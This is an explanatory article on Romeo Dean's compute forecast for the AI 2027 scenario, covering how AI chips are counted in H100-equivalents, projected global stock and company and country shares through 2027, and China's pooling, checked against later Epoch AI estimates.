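# Romeo Dean's forecast of how AI compute is divided among companies and countries

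## What does the forecast measure, and how is it built?

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts the future of AI, published a scenario called AI 2027. In it, AI systems become better programmers than people during 2027 and superintelligent soon afterwards, while an American company and a Chinese company race to build superintelligence first. Both companies are fictional. OpenBrain, the American one, stands for whichever firm has the most advanced models, and DeepCent stands for a Chinese national effort that concentrates the country's computing power in a single firm.

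How such a race goes depends a great deal on who has the chips. The story gives its numbers without justifying them, but AI 2027's *Research* page lists five supplements that do, covering compute (the computing power that chips supply), timelines, takeoff, the goals of AI systems and security. The compute supplement, by Romeo Dean, supports the scenario's claims that by 2027 companies will train models with 1,000 times the compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023, and will run hundreds of thousands of AI research assistants internally. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, Dean is a researcher at the project who specialises in forecasting the production and use of AI chips, and is one of the four people who wrote the scenario.

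In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) expects the world's stock of AI compute to grow tenfold between March 2025 and December 2027. Dean predicts that the leading AI companies will roughly triple their shares of it, with the front-runner reaching 15 to 20 percent. China is expected to keep a share of about 12 percent but turn nearly all of it over to one national project.

### The unit of account

Dean counts a chip as AI-relevant compute if it has a "total processing performance" of at least 4,000 and a "performance density" of at least 4. Total processing performance is the number of operations the chip does per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, does just under 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a score of about 15,800. Performance density is that score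 divided by the area of the silicon, and the H100's is 19.4. Dean set the thresholds just below the scores of the A100, Nvidia's best chip of 2021. As a rule of thumb, a chip qualifies if it is at least a quarter as efficient as an H100.

Dean then converts everything that passes into H100-equivalents (H100e), again by speed. Nvidia's B200, the H100's successor, does 2.5 times as many operations per second, so it counts as 2.5 H100e. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's inputs and progress, puts the older A100 at about 0.32 H100e in the sales table behind *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Chip counts are therefore a poor way to compare companies, since 100,000 chips equal about 32,000 H100e if they are A100s and 250,000 if they are B200s.

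Read strictly, the threshold of 4,000 excludes some chips that companies use for AI. The H20, which Nvidia cut down for the Chinese market, is only about 0.15 H100e in the same table, or a score of around 2,400. Google's TPU v5e, an in-house AI chip, scores around 3,100. Excluding such chips has little effect on the world total, since the nearly one million H20s sold in 2024 equal only about 140,000 H100e, but it matters more for a count of China's chips alone.

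A bigger problem with measuring by speed is that running a finished model ("inference") often depends more on how fast the chip can fetch data from memory. Dean notes that processing performance bears most directly on training, where chips do huge amounts of arithmetic in parallel. He still treats H100e as a strong proxy for inference, and switches to memory bandwidth only when working out how many AI researchers a lab could run. The proxy has since become weaker. According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Epoch AI, November 2026), capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The H100e figures therefore probably understate growth in the number of agents a company can run.

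### Owners and end-users

Microsoft owns many AI chips and rents a lot of them to OpenAI. Crediting the rented chips to both companies counts them twice, but crediting them only to Microsoft makes OpenAI appear to have almost no compute. Yet OpenAI probably used more compute at the end of 2025 than any other frontier developer, narrowly ahead of Google DeepMind, according to the median estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

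Dean divides the same global stock of AI compute twice, once by owner and once by end-user. Owners operate the chips, and end-users run their own AI work on them, whether they own or rent the hardware. Like Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle rent out chips, Amazon to Anthropic and Oracle to OpenAI. Google, Meta and xAI appear in both lists because they use much or all of what they own. Each column below is a complete division of the world's compute, so the entries in a row don't correspond to each other.

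| Owners | End-users |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | OpenAI |
| Google | Anthropic |
| Amazon | Google: AGI development |
| Meta | Google: everything else |
| xAI | Meta: AGI development |
| Oracle | Meta: everything else |
| China's big four (ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu) | xAI |
| The leading AI company | China: AGI development |
| Other American owners | Other American users |
| Owners everywhere else | Users everywhere else |

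Dean uses "AGI development" to mean work on frontier general-purpose AI, which excludes systems like the ones that choose what appears in an Instagram feed. The distinction matters a lot for Google and Meta, which own enormous amounts of AI compute and, by Dean's estimate, used most of it for recommendations in 2024. The second list has a row for China's AGI development but none for the rest of its AI work, so it isn't quite as exhaustive as Dean says. The list of owners includes "the leading AI company" because Dean expects the front-runner to start building its own data centres in late 2026.

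The end-user column is the most relevant to who wins an AI race. The forecast also uses the owner column because companies publish what they spend on hardware but mostly don't publish how much compute they use.

### The global stock, 2023 to 2027

The forecast divides total AI compute among companies and countries. Dean calculates the total by multiplying the area of AI silicon that the industry makes in a year, expressed as a number of H100-sized chips, by how much computing each unit of area does compared with an H100.

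| Year | Efficiency (H100 = 1) | Output (H100-sized chips) | Compute made that year (H100e) | Stock at year's end (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.66 | 3M | 2M | 4M |
| 2024 | 0.9 | 5.5M | 5M | 8.5M |
| 2025 | 1.22 | 9M | 11M | 18M |
| 2026 | 1.64 | 16M | 25M | 40M |
| 2027 | 2.4 | 25M | 60M | 100M |

For 2025, 9 million H100-sized chips at 1.22 times the H100's efficiency are equivalent to 11 million H100e. Adding these to the previous year's 8.5 million would give 19.5 million, but the table lists 18 million, presumably because Dean assumes that a chip stays usable for only about four years.

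The table depends on two growth rates. The first is chip efficiency, which improves 1.35-fold a year. Dean takes this historical trend from Epoch AI and checks it against Nvidia's product line. The H100 does about 1,000 trillion operations a second, and Dean expected Rubin, the generation after the B200, to do 6,000 trillion. Part of that sixfold gain comes from making the chip 2.4 times bigger. The remaining gain is 2.5-fold over three years, or about 1.35-fold a year.

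Dean forecasts that chip output will grow 1.65-fold a year. He identified two bottlenecks: advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory closely together, and high-bandwidth memory, which comes mainly from the Korean firm SK Hynix. Silicon wafers are not a bottleneck, because in 2023 AI chips took up at most 3 percent of the relevant production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most of these chips. Packaging capacity grew 2.5-fold in 2024, and TSMC planned for it to grow 1.6-fold a year after that. Dean guessed that the packaging and memory industries would both beat their plans and double capacity every year, then divided by 1.2 because each new generation of chips is harder to make, which gives about 1.65.

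Multiply the two rates and the result is 2.2, which Dean gives as 2.25-fold growth a year.

### The forecast against measured totals

Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Dean's forecast of 18 million, made in spring 2025, was very close, and the gap is well within the measurement error. Most of the ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* extend by a factor of about 1.5 above and below the central estimate, and the count leaves out smaller chip makers. Epoch AI also defines the H100e by 8-bit operations rather than by Dean's score, though it finds that this choice rarely changes how chips compare.

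The match is partly luck, however. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled during 2025, which implies a little under 7 million at the end of 2024. Dean started too high, at 8.5 million, and then grew the total too slowly, so the errors largely cancelled. Most of the excess seems to come from the oldest chips. Dean assumed that 2 million H100e existed before 2023, but the sales that Epoch AI lists for 2022 add up to less than 0.3 million, and older, slower chips seem unlikely to make up the difference. Some of the excess also comes from Google's chips. Dean put output outside Nvidia at 0.8 million H100e in 2023, mostly Google's, while Epoch AI's table has about 0.2 million for Google. Dean's figure for Nvidia, 1.2 million, is close to Epoch AI's 1.1 million. The excess in the starting stock matters less as newer chips make up more of the total, but a growth rate that is too low would make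 the later years of the forecast too small.

Sold chips take time to install, so not all of them are running yet. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025 if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two. Dean calls the total "available" compute but calculates it from production, so the 20 million sold is the fairer comparison. The 18 million is somewhat high as an estimate of chips in use.

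Dean forecasts 40 million H100e for the end of 2026. Nobody has published a total for that date yet, but it can be roughly estimated. Epoch AI's figures imply that about 12 million H100e had been sold by mid-2025. If the 2.6-fold annual growth that Li reports covers the following year, sales reached about 31 million by mid-2026, compared with about 27 million on Dean's path. Another half-year at the same pace would bring sales to about 50 million by the end of December. If installation takes three months, around 40 million of those would be running. Dean's 2026 figure therefore looks about right for working chips and too low for chips sold.

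Recent data on capacity and shipments do not clearly point to growth falling off before then. Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. It sees some hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant. In Dean's figures, yearly output grows between 2.2-fold and 2.5-fold, close to Epoch AI's rate. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, Google's chips alone accounted for 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, as much as Dean estimates the entire industry made in 2023. If 2.6-fold growth continued, sales would pass 100 million H100e in the autumn of 2027, slightly ahead of Dean's date.

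### How confident Dean is

Dean gives each part of the forecast a status label. The parts on production and distribution are both labeled "uncertain but informed", though the distribution part rests on "limited" public information. The part on how a lab divides its chips among training, experiments and other work is labeled "exploratory and uncertain", and Dean calls it a best guess. Two later parts, on automated AI research and on costs, revenue and power, have the same label as production. This is a little confusing, because Dean also warns that everything after the distribution part depends far more heavily on the rapid AI progress in the AI 2027 scenario. The production and distribution parts are supposed to be relatively independent of that progress, so someone who finds the scenario far-fetched could still accept them.

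The forecast of total compute is mostly independent of the scenario. The exception is that Dean raises chip efficiency in 2027 from 2.2 to 2.4 times the H100's, because AI systems are expected to be helping design specialised chips by then. Without this increase, output in 2027 falls only from 60 million H100e to 55 million. The shares depend more on the scenario, since they assume that AI companies' revenues grow fast enough to pay for the chips. Dean also gives most of the shares as single numbers without error ranges, so readers can't tell how far off a share would have to be before Dean would call it wrong.

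Nvidia gave firmer details of its Rubin chips at its GTC conference in March 2025, but Dean notes that the forecast doesn't incorporate them. It relies on earlier rumours and on Dean's own projection of Rubin's performance. That projection matters to the total because 60 million of the 100 million H100e are chips that the industry has yet to make in 2027, and Dean expects Rubin to be the standard chip by then. Epoch AI reports that Nvidia had only recently begun shipping Rubin by the autumn of 2026, and had booked no sales of it in the quarter that ended in July.

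## How much compute do the leading lab and its American rivals get?

Dean expects the leading lab to have about 40 times as much compute in December 2027 as it had three years earlier. He starts with who buys the chips and then works out who uses them.

### From budgets to chips

Microsoft's purchases in 2025 illustrate the method. It had announced $80 billion of AI spending for the year. About 55 percent of its spending went on AI servers in 2024, and Dean assumes 70 percent for 2025, or $56 billion. At about $23,000 per H100e, that buys 2.4 million H100e. Microsoft had paid around $39,000 each in 2024. The price fell mostly because of newer chips, since Dean expected a B200 to cost about 1.3 times as much as an H100 for 2.5 times the performance.

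| Buyer | Announced for 2025 | Share on AI servers, 2024 → 2025 | Spent on AI servers, 2025 | H100e gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $80B | 55% → 70% | $56B | 2.4M |
| Amazon | $100B | 33% → 48% | $48B | 2.2M |
| Google | $75B | 42% → 58% | $44B | 2.2M |
| Meta | $65B | 50% → 54% | $35B | 1.6M |
| xAI | $30B, all on servers | – | $30B | 1.3M |

Dean gives no reason for the higher percentages. At 55 percent, Microsoft would gain 1.9 million H100e instead of 2.4 million. The five gains add up to 9.7 million H100e, nearly 90 percent of what Dean expects the industry to make in 2025. That leaves 1.3 million for Oracle, the cloud company CoreWeave, China and everyone else, which seems too little.

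Dean's clearest overestimate is for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which SpaceX has since bought and renamed SpaceXAI. On Dean's numbers, it would have owned about 1.5 million H100e at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts the capacity of xAI's two data centres near Memphis, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, at about 550,000 H100e on that date. They reached 1.4 million around the middle of 2026.

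### Who owns the chips

Dean doesn't repeat this calculation for 2026 and 2027. The shares for the end of 2027 are judgements about who will have the money and motive to keep buying.

| Owner | End of 2024 | End of 2027 | Dean's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 13% | 18% | Builds aggressively to supply OpenAI |
| Google | 21% | 18% | Already has a surplus of compute, so expands more slowly |
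| Amazon | about 16% | 18% | Demand from Anthropic and from its own AI work |
| Meta | 12% | 9% | Revenue from its mostly open models lags behind |
| xAI | 2% | 9% | Musk's backing and decent revenue pay for about $100B of hardware |
| Rest of the US | 18% | 9% | Bigger buyers crowd out firms like Oracle and CoreWeave |
| The leading lab | 0% | 6% | Builds its own data centres from late 2026, for about $90B |

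Amazon's share for 2024 is 100 percent minus all the other shares. Chinese companies and owners in other countries hold the remaining 18 percent in 2024 and 13 percent in 2027.

So far Google's share has gone up instead of down. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about 1.4 million H100e at the end of 2024, or roughly 20 percent of the chips sold worldwide, which is close to Dean's figure. A year later it owned about 5 million, or 25 percent, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

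Price may be part of the explanation, since a company that gets its compute cheaply has less reason to slow down. Dean estimated that Google paid $22,000 per H100e in 2024, thanks to its in-house chips, while Microsoft, Amazon and Meta paid $36,000 to $39,000. Dean expected the gap to almost close in 2025. But the research firm SemiAnalysis, which Epoch AI cites, estimates that a recent Google chip costs 44 percent less per hour to own and run than the comparable Nvidia chip.

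Overall, ownership of AI compute has also concentrated faster than Dean expected. Epoch AI finds that the five hyperscalers held 63 percent of the world's AI compute in early 2024 and 71 percent at the end of 2025. In Dean's forecast, the combined share of the four hyperscalers he lists separately rises only from 62 percent to 63 percent over three years. Dean was right that the largest companies would crowd out smaller owners, but some of those owners are still large. CoreWeave, for example, probably owned more compute than xAI at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

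The forecasting site Metaculus (2025) asked what share of all compute the largest holder will have at the start of 2028. The 85 people who had answered by late 2025 put it at 25.4 percent. If holding compute means owning it, that is about the share Google already has. Dean forecasts three companies tied at 18 percent.

The 6 percent of the world's compute that the leading lab owns in Dean's forecast is still hard to judge. The forecast has the lab spending $90 billion on 6 million H100e at $15,000 each, the average price it gives for 2027. As of September 2026, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI and Anthropic still owned very little of the hardware they used. OpenAI's recent deals are mostly for more rented capacity. *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that in November OpenAI agreed to rent 457 megawatts of AMD chips from the cloud company TensorWave over six years. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt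 AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) describes a far larger deal from August. A company that leases a campus can still buy the chips inside it, so the August deal is compatible with Dean's forecast. Still, going from owning very little hardware to owning 6 percent of the world's compute by the end of 2027 would be very fast.

### Who uses them

Dean's estimate for OpenAI starts from what the company spends to rent chips. OpenAI expected to spend $5.4 billion on computing in 2024, enough to rent roughly 250,000 H100s all year at about $2.50 an hour each, the price Dean used in an online discussion under the username romeo. Dean assumes that OpenAI was adding chips quickly and ended the year with 460,000, or about 5 percent of the world's stock.

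| End-user | End of 2024 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5% | 20% |
| Google: AGI development | 6% | 16% |
| xAI | 2% | 12% |
| Anthropic | 4% | 11% |
| Meta: AGI development | 4% | 6% |
| All five | 21% | 65% |

OpenAI is in the top row of the table because Dean assumes, for illustration, that it will still be the leading lab in 2027. Microsoft and Amazon build computing capacity for OpenAI and Anthropic. Google and Meta increase their compute for AGI development mostly by reassigning chips. Dean estimates that each used about 30 percent of its fleet for this purpose in 2024, and expects the figure to reach 90 percent at Google and 80 percent at Meta. The share held by other users in America and the rest of the world falls.

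The 40-fold growth follows from the OpenAI row. Twenty percent of 100 million H100e is 20 million, which is 43 times 460,000. Dean splits this into a factor of about 10 from growth in the global stock and about 4 from OpenAI's larger share. Measured from December 2024, the first factor is closer to 12. Each year the stock grows 2.25-fold and OpenAI's share grows 1.5-fold, so its compute grows 3.4-fold a year, or 39-fold over three years. A lab that kept its 5 percent share would still end up with more than ten times the compute.

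Dean's figures for the largest labs' shares of compute differ slightly but fit together well enough. The summary gives the largest two or three labs 15 to 20 percent each. OpenAI is at the top of that range, with 20 percent in the detailed forecast, and Google is near the bottom. The calculation of OpenAI's last training run uses 18 percent, which covers August to December 2027, when the company's share is still rising.

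xAI's 12 percent is harder to explain. Dean writes that xAI uses all the compute it owns, but it owns only 9 percent. It could rent the rest, except that the end-user shares for 2027 then add up to about 104 percent, whereas those for 2024 add up to exactly 100. With xAI at 9 percent the 2027 total would be about 101, which could just be rounding, so 9 percent is the more consistent figure. Meta has a smaller mismatch. Dean gives it 9 percent of the stock but also 7.5 million H100e, which is 7.5 percent, and its 6 percent for AGI development is 80 percent of the lower number.

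### The labs at the end of 2025

Dean gives one explicit figure for this period. OpenBrain uses 9 percent of 18 million H100e, or about 1.6 million, while it trains the scenario's Agent-1 model between July 2025 and February 2026. Epoch AI's median estimate for OpenAI in December 2025 is 1.74 million.

The other labs can be compared by assuming that each share grows at a steady rate between Dean's figures for 2024 and 2027.

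| Lab | Share on Dean's path | Epoch AI's estimate, H100e (90% interval) | Share of all chips sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8% | 1.74M (1.25M–2.19M) | 9% |
| Google DeepMind | 8% | 1.58M (1.01M–2.55M) | 8% |
| Anthropic | 6% | 1.19M (0.84M–1.72M) | 6% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 5% | 1.00M (0.61M–1.64M) | 5% |
| xAI | 3–4% | 0.62M (0.55M–0.70M) | 3% |
| All five | 30% | 6.1M | 31% |

This is a very good match, though the estimates aren't equally solid. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts this to chips using the mix that Nvidia was selling as OpenAI expanded, and gets nearly the same answer, 1.64 million, from OpenAI's spending. For Anthropic, the main evidence is a memo from OpenAI to its own investors, which puts Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. The memo's figure may be too high, because Anthropic's reported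 spending of $6.8 billion was only 42 percent of OpenAI's, although Anthropic also rents cheaper chips. The figures for Google and Meta rely heavily on guesses about how each company divides its chips.

The five labs' share also depends on which total is used. Their chips are all running, so it may be fairer to compare them with the roughly 16 million H100e in use at the time, of which the labs had 38 percent. Compute was therefore concentrating at least as fast as Dean expected.

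Epoch AI cites outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, and infers that their compute will grow roughly fourfold again. OpenAI would then have about 7 million H100e. If the industry has sold 50 million by then, OpenAI's share would be 14 percent, the same as Dean's figure for April 2026 to March 2027. Anthropic would have almost 10 percent, a year before Dean expected it to reach 11. OpenAI internally forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts for 2027, and Dean's figure for the leading lab is 10.

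### When labs rent to each other

The forecast for xAI has been less accurate, because Dean assumed that xAI would use all the compute it owned. In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, according to Epoch AI. It also agreed to rent 110,000 chips to Google from October for $920 million a month, and signed a smaller deal with the startup Reflection AI.

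Epoch AI estimates that the Anthropic deal left xAI with about 1.1 million H100e in mid-2026, and Google's chips take away about 280,000 more. Colossus 2 should grow to about 1.8 million by early 2027. xAI would need 9 million to own the 9 percent of the world's compute that Dean forecasts for December 2027. Anthropic has more customers than it can easily serve and is paying its rival xAI for chips. A forecast that ties each lab's compute to what its owner builds would miss this kind of transfer.

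Dean's division of Google's fleet also leaves nothing for outside customers, and here the problem is larger. Google says that about half of its AI compute went to its cloud business in 2025, and it expects slightly more than half in 2026. Some of that runs Google's own Gemini models for businesses, but much of it goes to other companies, including Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind used about 46 percent of Google's running compute at the end of 2025, with a range of 32 to 67 percent. For DeepMind to get Dean's figure of 90 percent, Google would have to give up most of its rental business. If DeepMind's share stayed at 46 percent, it would have only about 12 percent of the world's compute even if Google had a quarter, compared with the 16 percent Dean forecasts for DeepMind.

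### Can revenue pay for it?

Dean forecasts that the leading lab will spend $16 billion on compute in 2025, $40 billion in 2026 and $100 billion in 2027, while its annual revenue rises from $14 billion to $45 billion to $140 billion. Soon after publication, Randaly (2025) called the $140 billion figure implausible in *Comments on "AI 2027"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, because OpenAI didn't expect its revenue to pass $125 billion until 2029.

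Randaly worried more about profit. By Randaly's estimate, serving customers used about 75 percent of an AI company's revenue, and OpenAI owed Microsoft another 20 percent, which left almost nothing for research. Investors would have to cover the rest, and they eventually want profits. Randaly put the research budget for 2028 at $183 billion, more than all the venture capital invested in business software worldwide in 2024. Companies would have to raise that money in 2027 based on their existing accounts. Randaly expected them to fail to raise it and to cut research that year, just when research accelerates in the scenario.

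Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that a lab can stop losing money by cutting research, and that no lab falls behind if they all have to cut at once. Randaly answered that such a cut would itself make the forecast wrong, which seems right.

Dean, replying as romeo, said that OpenAI's own projections are the wrong comparison because OpenBrain is whichever lab is ahead, and that AI 2027 describes the single most likely course of events, which is on the fast side, rather than a median. If AI agents become as capable as they are in the scenario, Dean thought $140 billion in revenue might even be low, since Microsoft's office-software division already makes around $100 billion a year. Dean agreed that the figure would be a poor median forecast for someone who doesn't assume the scenario's progress. This concession is significant because the leading lab's 20 percent share depends on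 that revenue.

So far revenue has grown faster than the scenario predicted. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year in 2025, compared with the predicted $18 billion, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). The scenario predicts that the leading company will reach $55 billion in 2026. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's revenue rose from $9 billion a year to $30 billion in the first quarter and was approaching $45 billion by May. Spending is also ahead. OpenAI paid about $16.3 billion for cloud compute in 2025, almost exactly Dean's figure, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026.

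Randaly was therefore too pessimistic about revenue, at least through mid-2026. But OpenAI still needs outside money on a scale that Randaly thought nobody would provide. It told investors in February that it planned to spend about $600 billion on compute, and by July the figure was $856 billion, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). In July it also projected that it would burn $278 billion in cash, less than it had projected earlier.

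### How long can the shares keep rising?

A lab's compute can grow faster than the world's total only until the lab has all of it. Epoch AI, in an article Dean gave feedback on, estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's running compute at the end of 2025. If they had 20 percent and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's total tripled, their share would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80 percent within five. By the end of 2027 it would be 36 percent, not far from the 31 percent Dean forecasts for them.

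Once the labs can no longer increase their share of the world's compute, they can grow only as fast as the industry makes chips. Investment in AI chips and data centres was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 percent of the world's output. Epoch AI calculates that the industry would have to more than double that investment every year to keep quadrupling the labs' compute. It considers this feasible only if AI starts to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

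The limit could arrive sooner than in this example. If the world's compute keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, the rate Li found, the two labs' share doubles in about 19 months. Their rivals also want the same chips. In Dean's forecast, the five American labs and China's AGI effort together use about three-quarters of all AI compute by December 2027. From then on, the leading lab could double its 20 percent share only by taking nearly all the compute outside these six efforts or by taking chips from its rivals.

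## How much compute does China get, and how far behind is DeepCent?

China's effort is the only one of these six that a government directs. Dean forecasts that DeepCent will have 12 percent of the world's compute in December 2027, compared with 20 percent for OpenBrain.

### China's total share

Dean starts with the 9 percent of the world's compute that ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu owned at the end of 2024. Owners outside America and China had another 9 percent, much of it in Malaysia and Singapore, where Dean thinks Chinese companies probably use the chips on site or smuggle them home. Dean therefore assigns half of this second 9 percent to China, which brings China's share to 13.5 percent, rounded up to 14.

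The same rule gives China 10.5 percent in 2027, when the big four own 8 percent and the rest of the world owns 5 percent. Dean forecasts 13 percent instead, or about 12 percent in the summary. Dean attributes the difference to weak enforcement of export controls, which lets other Chinese organisations smuggle in significant quantities of chips.

Dean's list of owners leaves little room for those chips. It already adds up to 100 percent, and only the row for the rest of the world could include other Chinese owners. Reaching 13 percent would require assigning that entire row to China, since 8 plus 5 is 13. Europe, Japan and the Gulf would then own no AI compute that China wasn't using. Lowering China's share to 10.5 percent would also remove more than half of the excess in the 2027 end-user shares, which add up to about 104 percent. The lower number therefore fits the rest of the forecast better.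 The difference is 2.5 million H100e, more than OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

### Pooling

DeepCent's size depends much more on pooling, which means directing a country's compute to a single AI project instead of many companies, than on China's share of the world's compute. Dean estimates that in late 2024 China had 14 percent of the world's compute and its companies devoted 20 percent of that to AGI development, or just under 3 percent of the world total. For 2027, he forecasts 90 percent of a 13 percent share, or about 12 percent of the world total.

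Dean's text is inconsistent about the starting share of compute that China devotes to AGI development. In the passage on 2027, this share rises from 40 percent of China's compute and 2 percent of the world's. But China has 14 percent of the world's compute, and 40 percent of that would be 5.6 percent. Only the 20 percent figure fits a starting share of 2 to 3 percent of the world's compute.

On these numbers, the compute behind China's AGI work grows 50-fold, from about 240,000 H100e to 12 million. The leading lab's compute grows slightly less. For China, growth in the global stock accounts for a factor of about 12 and pooling for a factor of 4.5. Without further pooling, China's AGI work would have 2.6 million H100e at the end of 2027.

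China could reach 90 percent mostly by controlling where new chips go, without requiring ByteDance to switch off its video recommendations. China's other AI work used a little under 1 million H100e in 2024, and the 10 percent left over in 2027 would be 1.3 million.

Combining the chips into one project is harder. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* says that China's domestic supply is split among many developers and that the chips tend to have a lot of defects. Epoch AI thinks this makes large training runs much more difficult, though not impossible.

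### DeepCent in the scenario

In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the pooling begins in mid-2026, when China has 3 million H100e, twice as many as a year earlier, from smuggled, Huawei-made and legally imported chips. China's leader nationalises AI research and creates a Centralized Development Zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, which will house an enormous data centre for DeepCent. The group of companies led by DeepCent uses almost half of China's compute, and over 80 percent of new chips go to the zone. The rest of the compute mostly runs recommendation systems and other services or is spread across many small clusters. The companies share only ideas at first, but by the end of the year they also share models and divide tasks among their data centres.

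In February 2027 the zone has 2 million H100e, or 40 percent of China's compute. This implies that China has 5 million in total, about 11 percent of the world stock Dean forecasts. OpenBrain has twice as much compute as DeepCent.

DeepCent has other handicaps that an H100e count doesn't include. It needs more chips to get the same processing power, it uses several incompatible kinds of chip, and their software is less mature, so training is slower and fails more often. Kokotajlo and colleagues assume that Agent-2, an OpenBrain model that China steals that month, fixes most of this within a month or so. If it didn't, DeepCent's effective compute would be well below its nominal share.

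In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* scenario, DeepCent uses almost all of China's compute by August 2027. China has 10 percent of the world's compute, while American companies have 70 percent, including OpenBrain's 20 percent. The 10 percent figure matches Dean's rule for counting China's compute, although Dean himself states 13 percent. DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain, down from six in mid-2026, largely because of theft. The gap is more likely to widen than to shrink, because DeepCent's AI systems speed up its research 10-fold while OpenBrain's provide a 25-fold speedup.

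America could pool its compute too. In the scenario, the White House draws up a plan to seize the data centres of trailing companies under the Defense Production Act and hand them to OpenBrain. This would raise OpenBrain's share from 20 to 50 percent, five times DeepCent's.

### Three measures of the gap

The size of America's lead depends on what one compares. For whole countries, *Why America Wins*, an AI Futures Project blog post answering critics of the scenario, estimates that America had about 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024, China 15 percent and everyone else 10 percent. It forecasts little change through 2027. Dean's shares allow two other comparisons.

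| Comparison | End of 2024 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| America and China | 75% to 15% (5 to 1) | 75% to 15% (5 to 1) |
| Leading lab and China's AGI development | 5% to 2.8% (1.8 to 1) | 20% to 11.7% (1.7 to 1) |
| Leading lab's advantage in H100e | 0.2M | 8M |

Dean's end-user shares give a similar US-to-China ratio for 2024, 68 percent to 14 percent, but about 6 to 1 for 2027. The absolute compute gap between the projects grows nearly 40-fold, though their ratio hardly changes. Eight million H100e is almost as much AI compute as Dean thinks the whole world had at the end of 2024.

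The 2024 ratio of 1.8 to 1 overstates China's position, because its AGI development wasn't a single project. The AI Futures Project estimates that DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese lab, had barely 1 percent of the world's compute. OpenAI therefore had at least 5 times as much compute as DeepSeek, and the ratio falls to 1.7 to 1 only if China's AGI compute is pooled.

The table below shows OpenBrain's compute advantage over DeepCent at the end of 2027 if China pools less of its compute. Because OpenBrain's compute grows 3.4-fold a year, each ratio can be roughly converted into the number of months since OpenBrain had as much compute as DeepCent has then.

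| Portion of its compute that China pools | If China has 13% of the world's compute | If China has 10.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.7 to 1 (5 months) | 2.1 to 1 (7 months) |
| 50% | 3.1 to 1 (11 months) | 3.8 to 1 (13 months) |
| 20%, as in 2024 | 7.7 to 1 (20 months) | 9.5 to 1 (22 months) |

These are lags in compute, and lags in capability could be shorter or longer. Still, the top row is close to the AI Futures Project's estimate that China lags by 3 to 6 months through 2028. If China pools only half its compute, the lag roughly doubles. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, also suggests that American systems might be one to two years more advanced. On compute alone, that would correspond to China pooling half its compute or less.

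### Why a fivefold lead is worth only a few months

*Why America Wins*, by the AI Futures Project, traces America's advantage to TSMC's reliance on equipment from America and its allies. Export controls have been leaky, but the project tentatively estimates that they still make compute about 60 percent more expensive for Chinese companies. According to public reports, Chinese companies also spent about a quarter as much on AI chips in 2025 as American ones.

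The project concludes that the 5 to 1 gap will stay the same size, but if its own numbers are right, the gap should widen a little. China would spend a quarter as much as America and pay 1.6 times the price, so America would add compute more than six times as fast. The difference in spending has also remained very large. In written testimony to a congressional committee in 2026, the China analyst Kyle Chan compared Alibaba's plan to invest $53 billion over three years with the $650 billion that four American companies planned to spend in 2026 alone.

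America's lead in the AI race is much smaller than its lead in chips because it divides its chips among many companies. The project estimates that even Google had only about 15 percent of the world's compute and didn't use all of it for AI. In the scenario, China has 15 percent of the world's compute and gathers 10 percent into one effort, while the leading American lab has 15 to 20 percent, or 1.5 to 2 times as much. The project considers this a cautious estimate of America's advantage because it assumes that America keeps enforcing export controls badly and barely pools its compute, while China pools nearly everything within about a year.

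Critics answered that China could make up for its lack of chips with better researchers, since it has four times America's population and produces twice as many PhDs in science and engineering. The project gives three replies. First, companies constantly learn each other's methods from published papers and from the people they hire away, so no country can keep a large lead in algorithms for long. Second, America is probably ahead in algorithms already, and it recruits researchers from all over the world. Third, researchers need compute to test their ideas. The project models a case in which AI systems as productive as the best human researchers expand the pool of research talent 1,000-fold, and finds that progress speeds up only 25-fold. It therefore argues that having two to four times the talent would make little difference.

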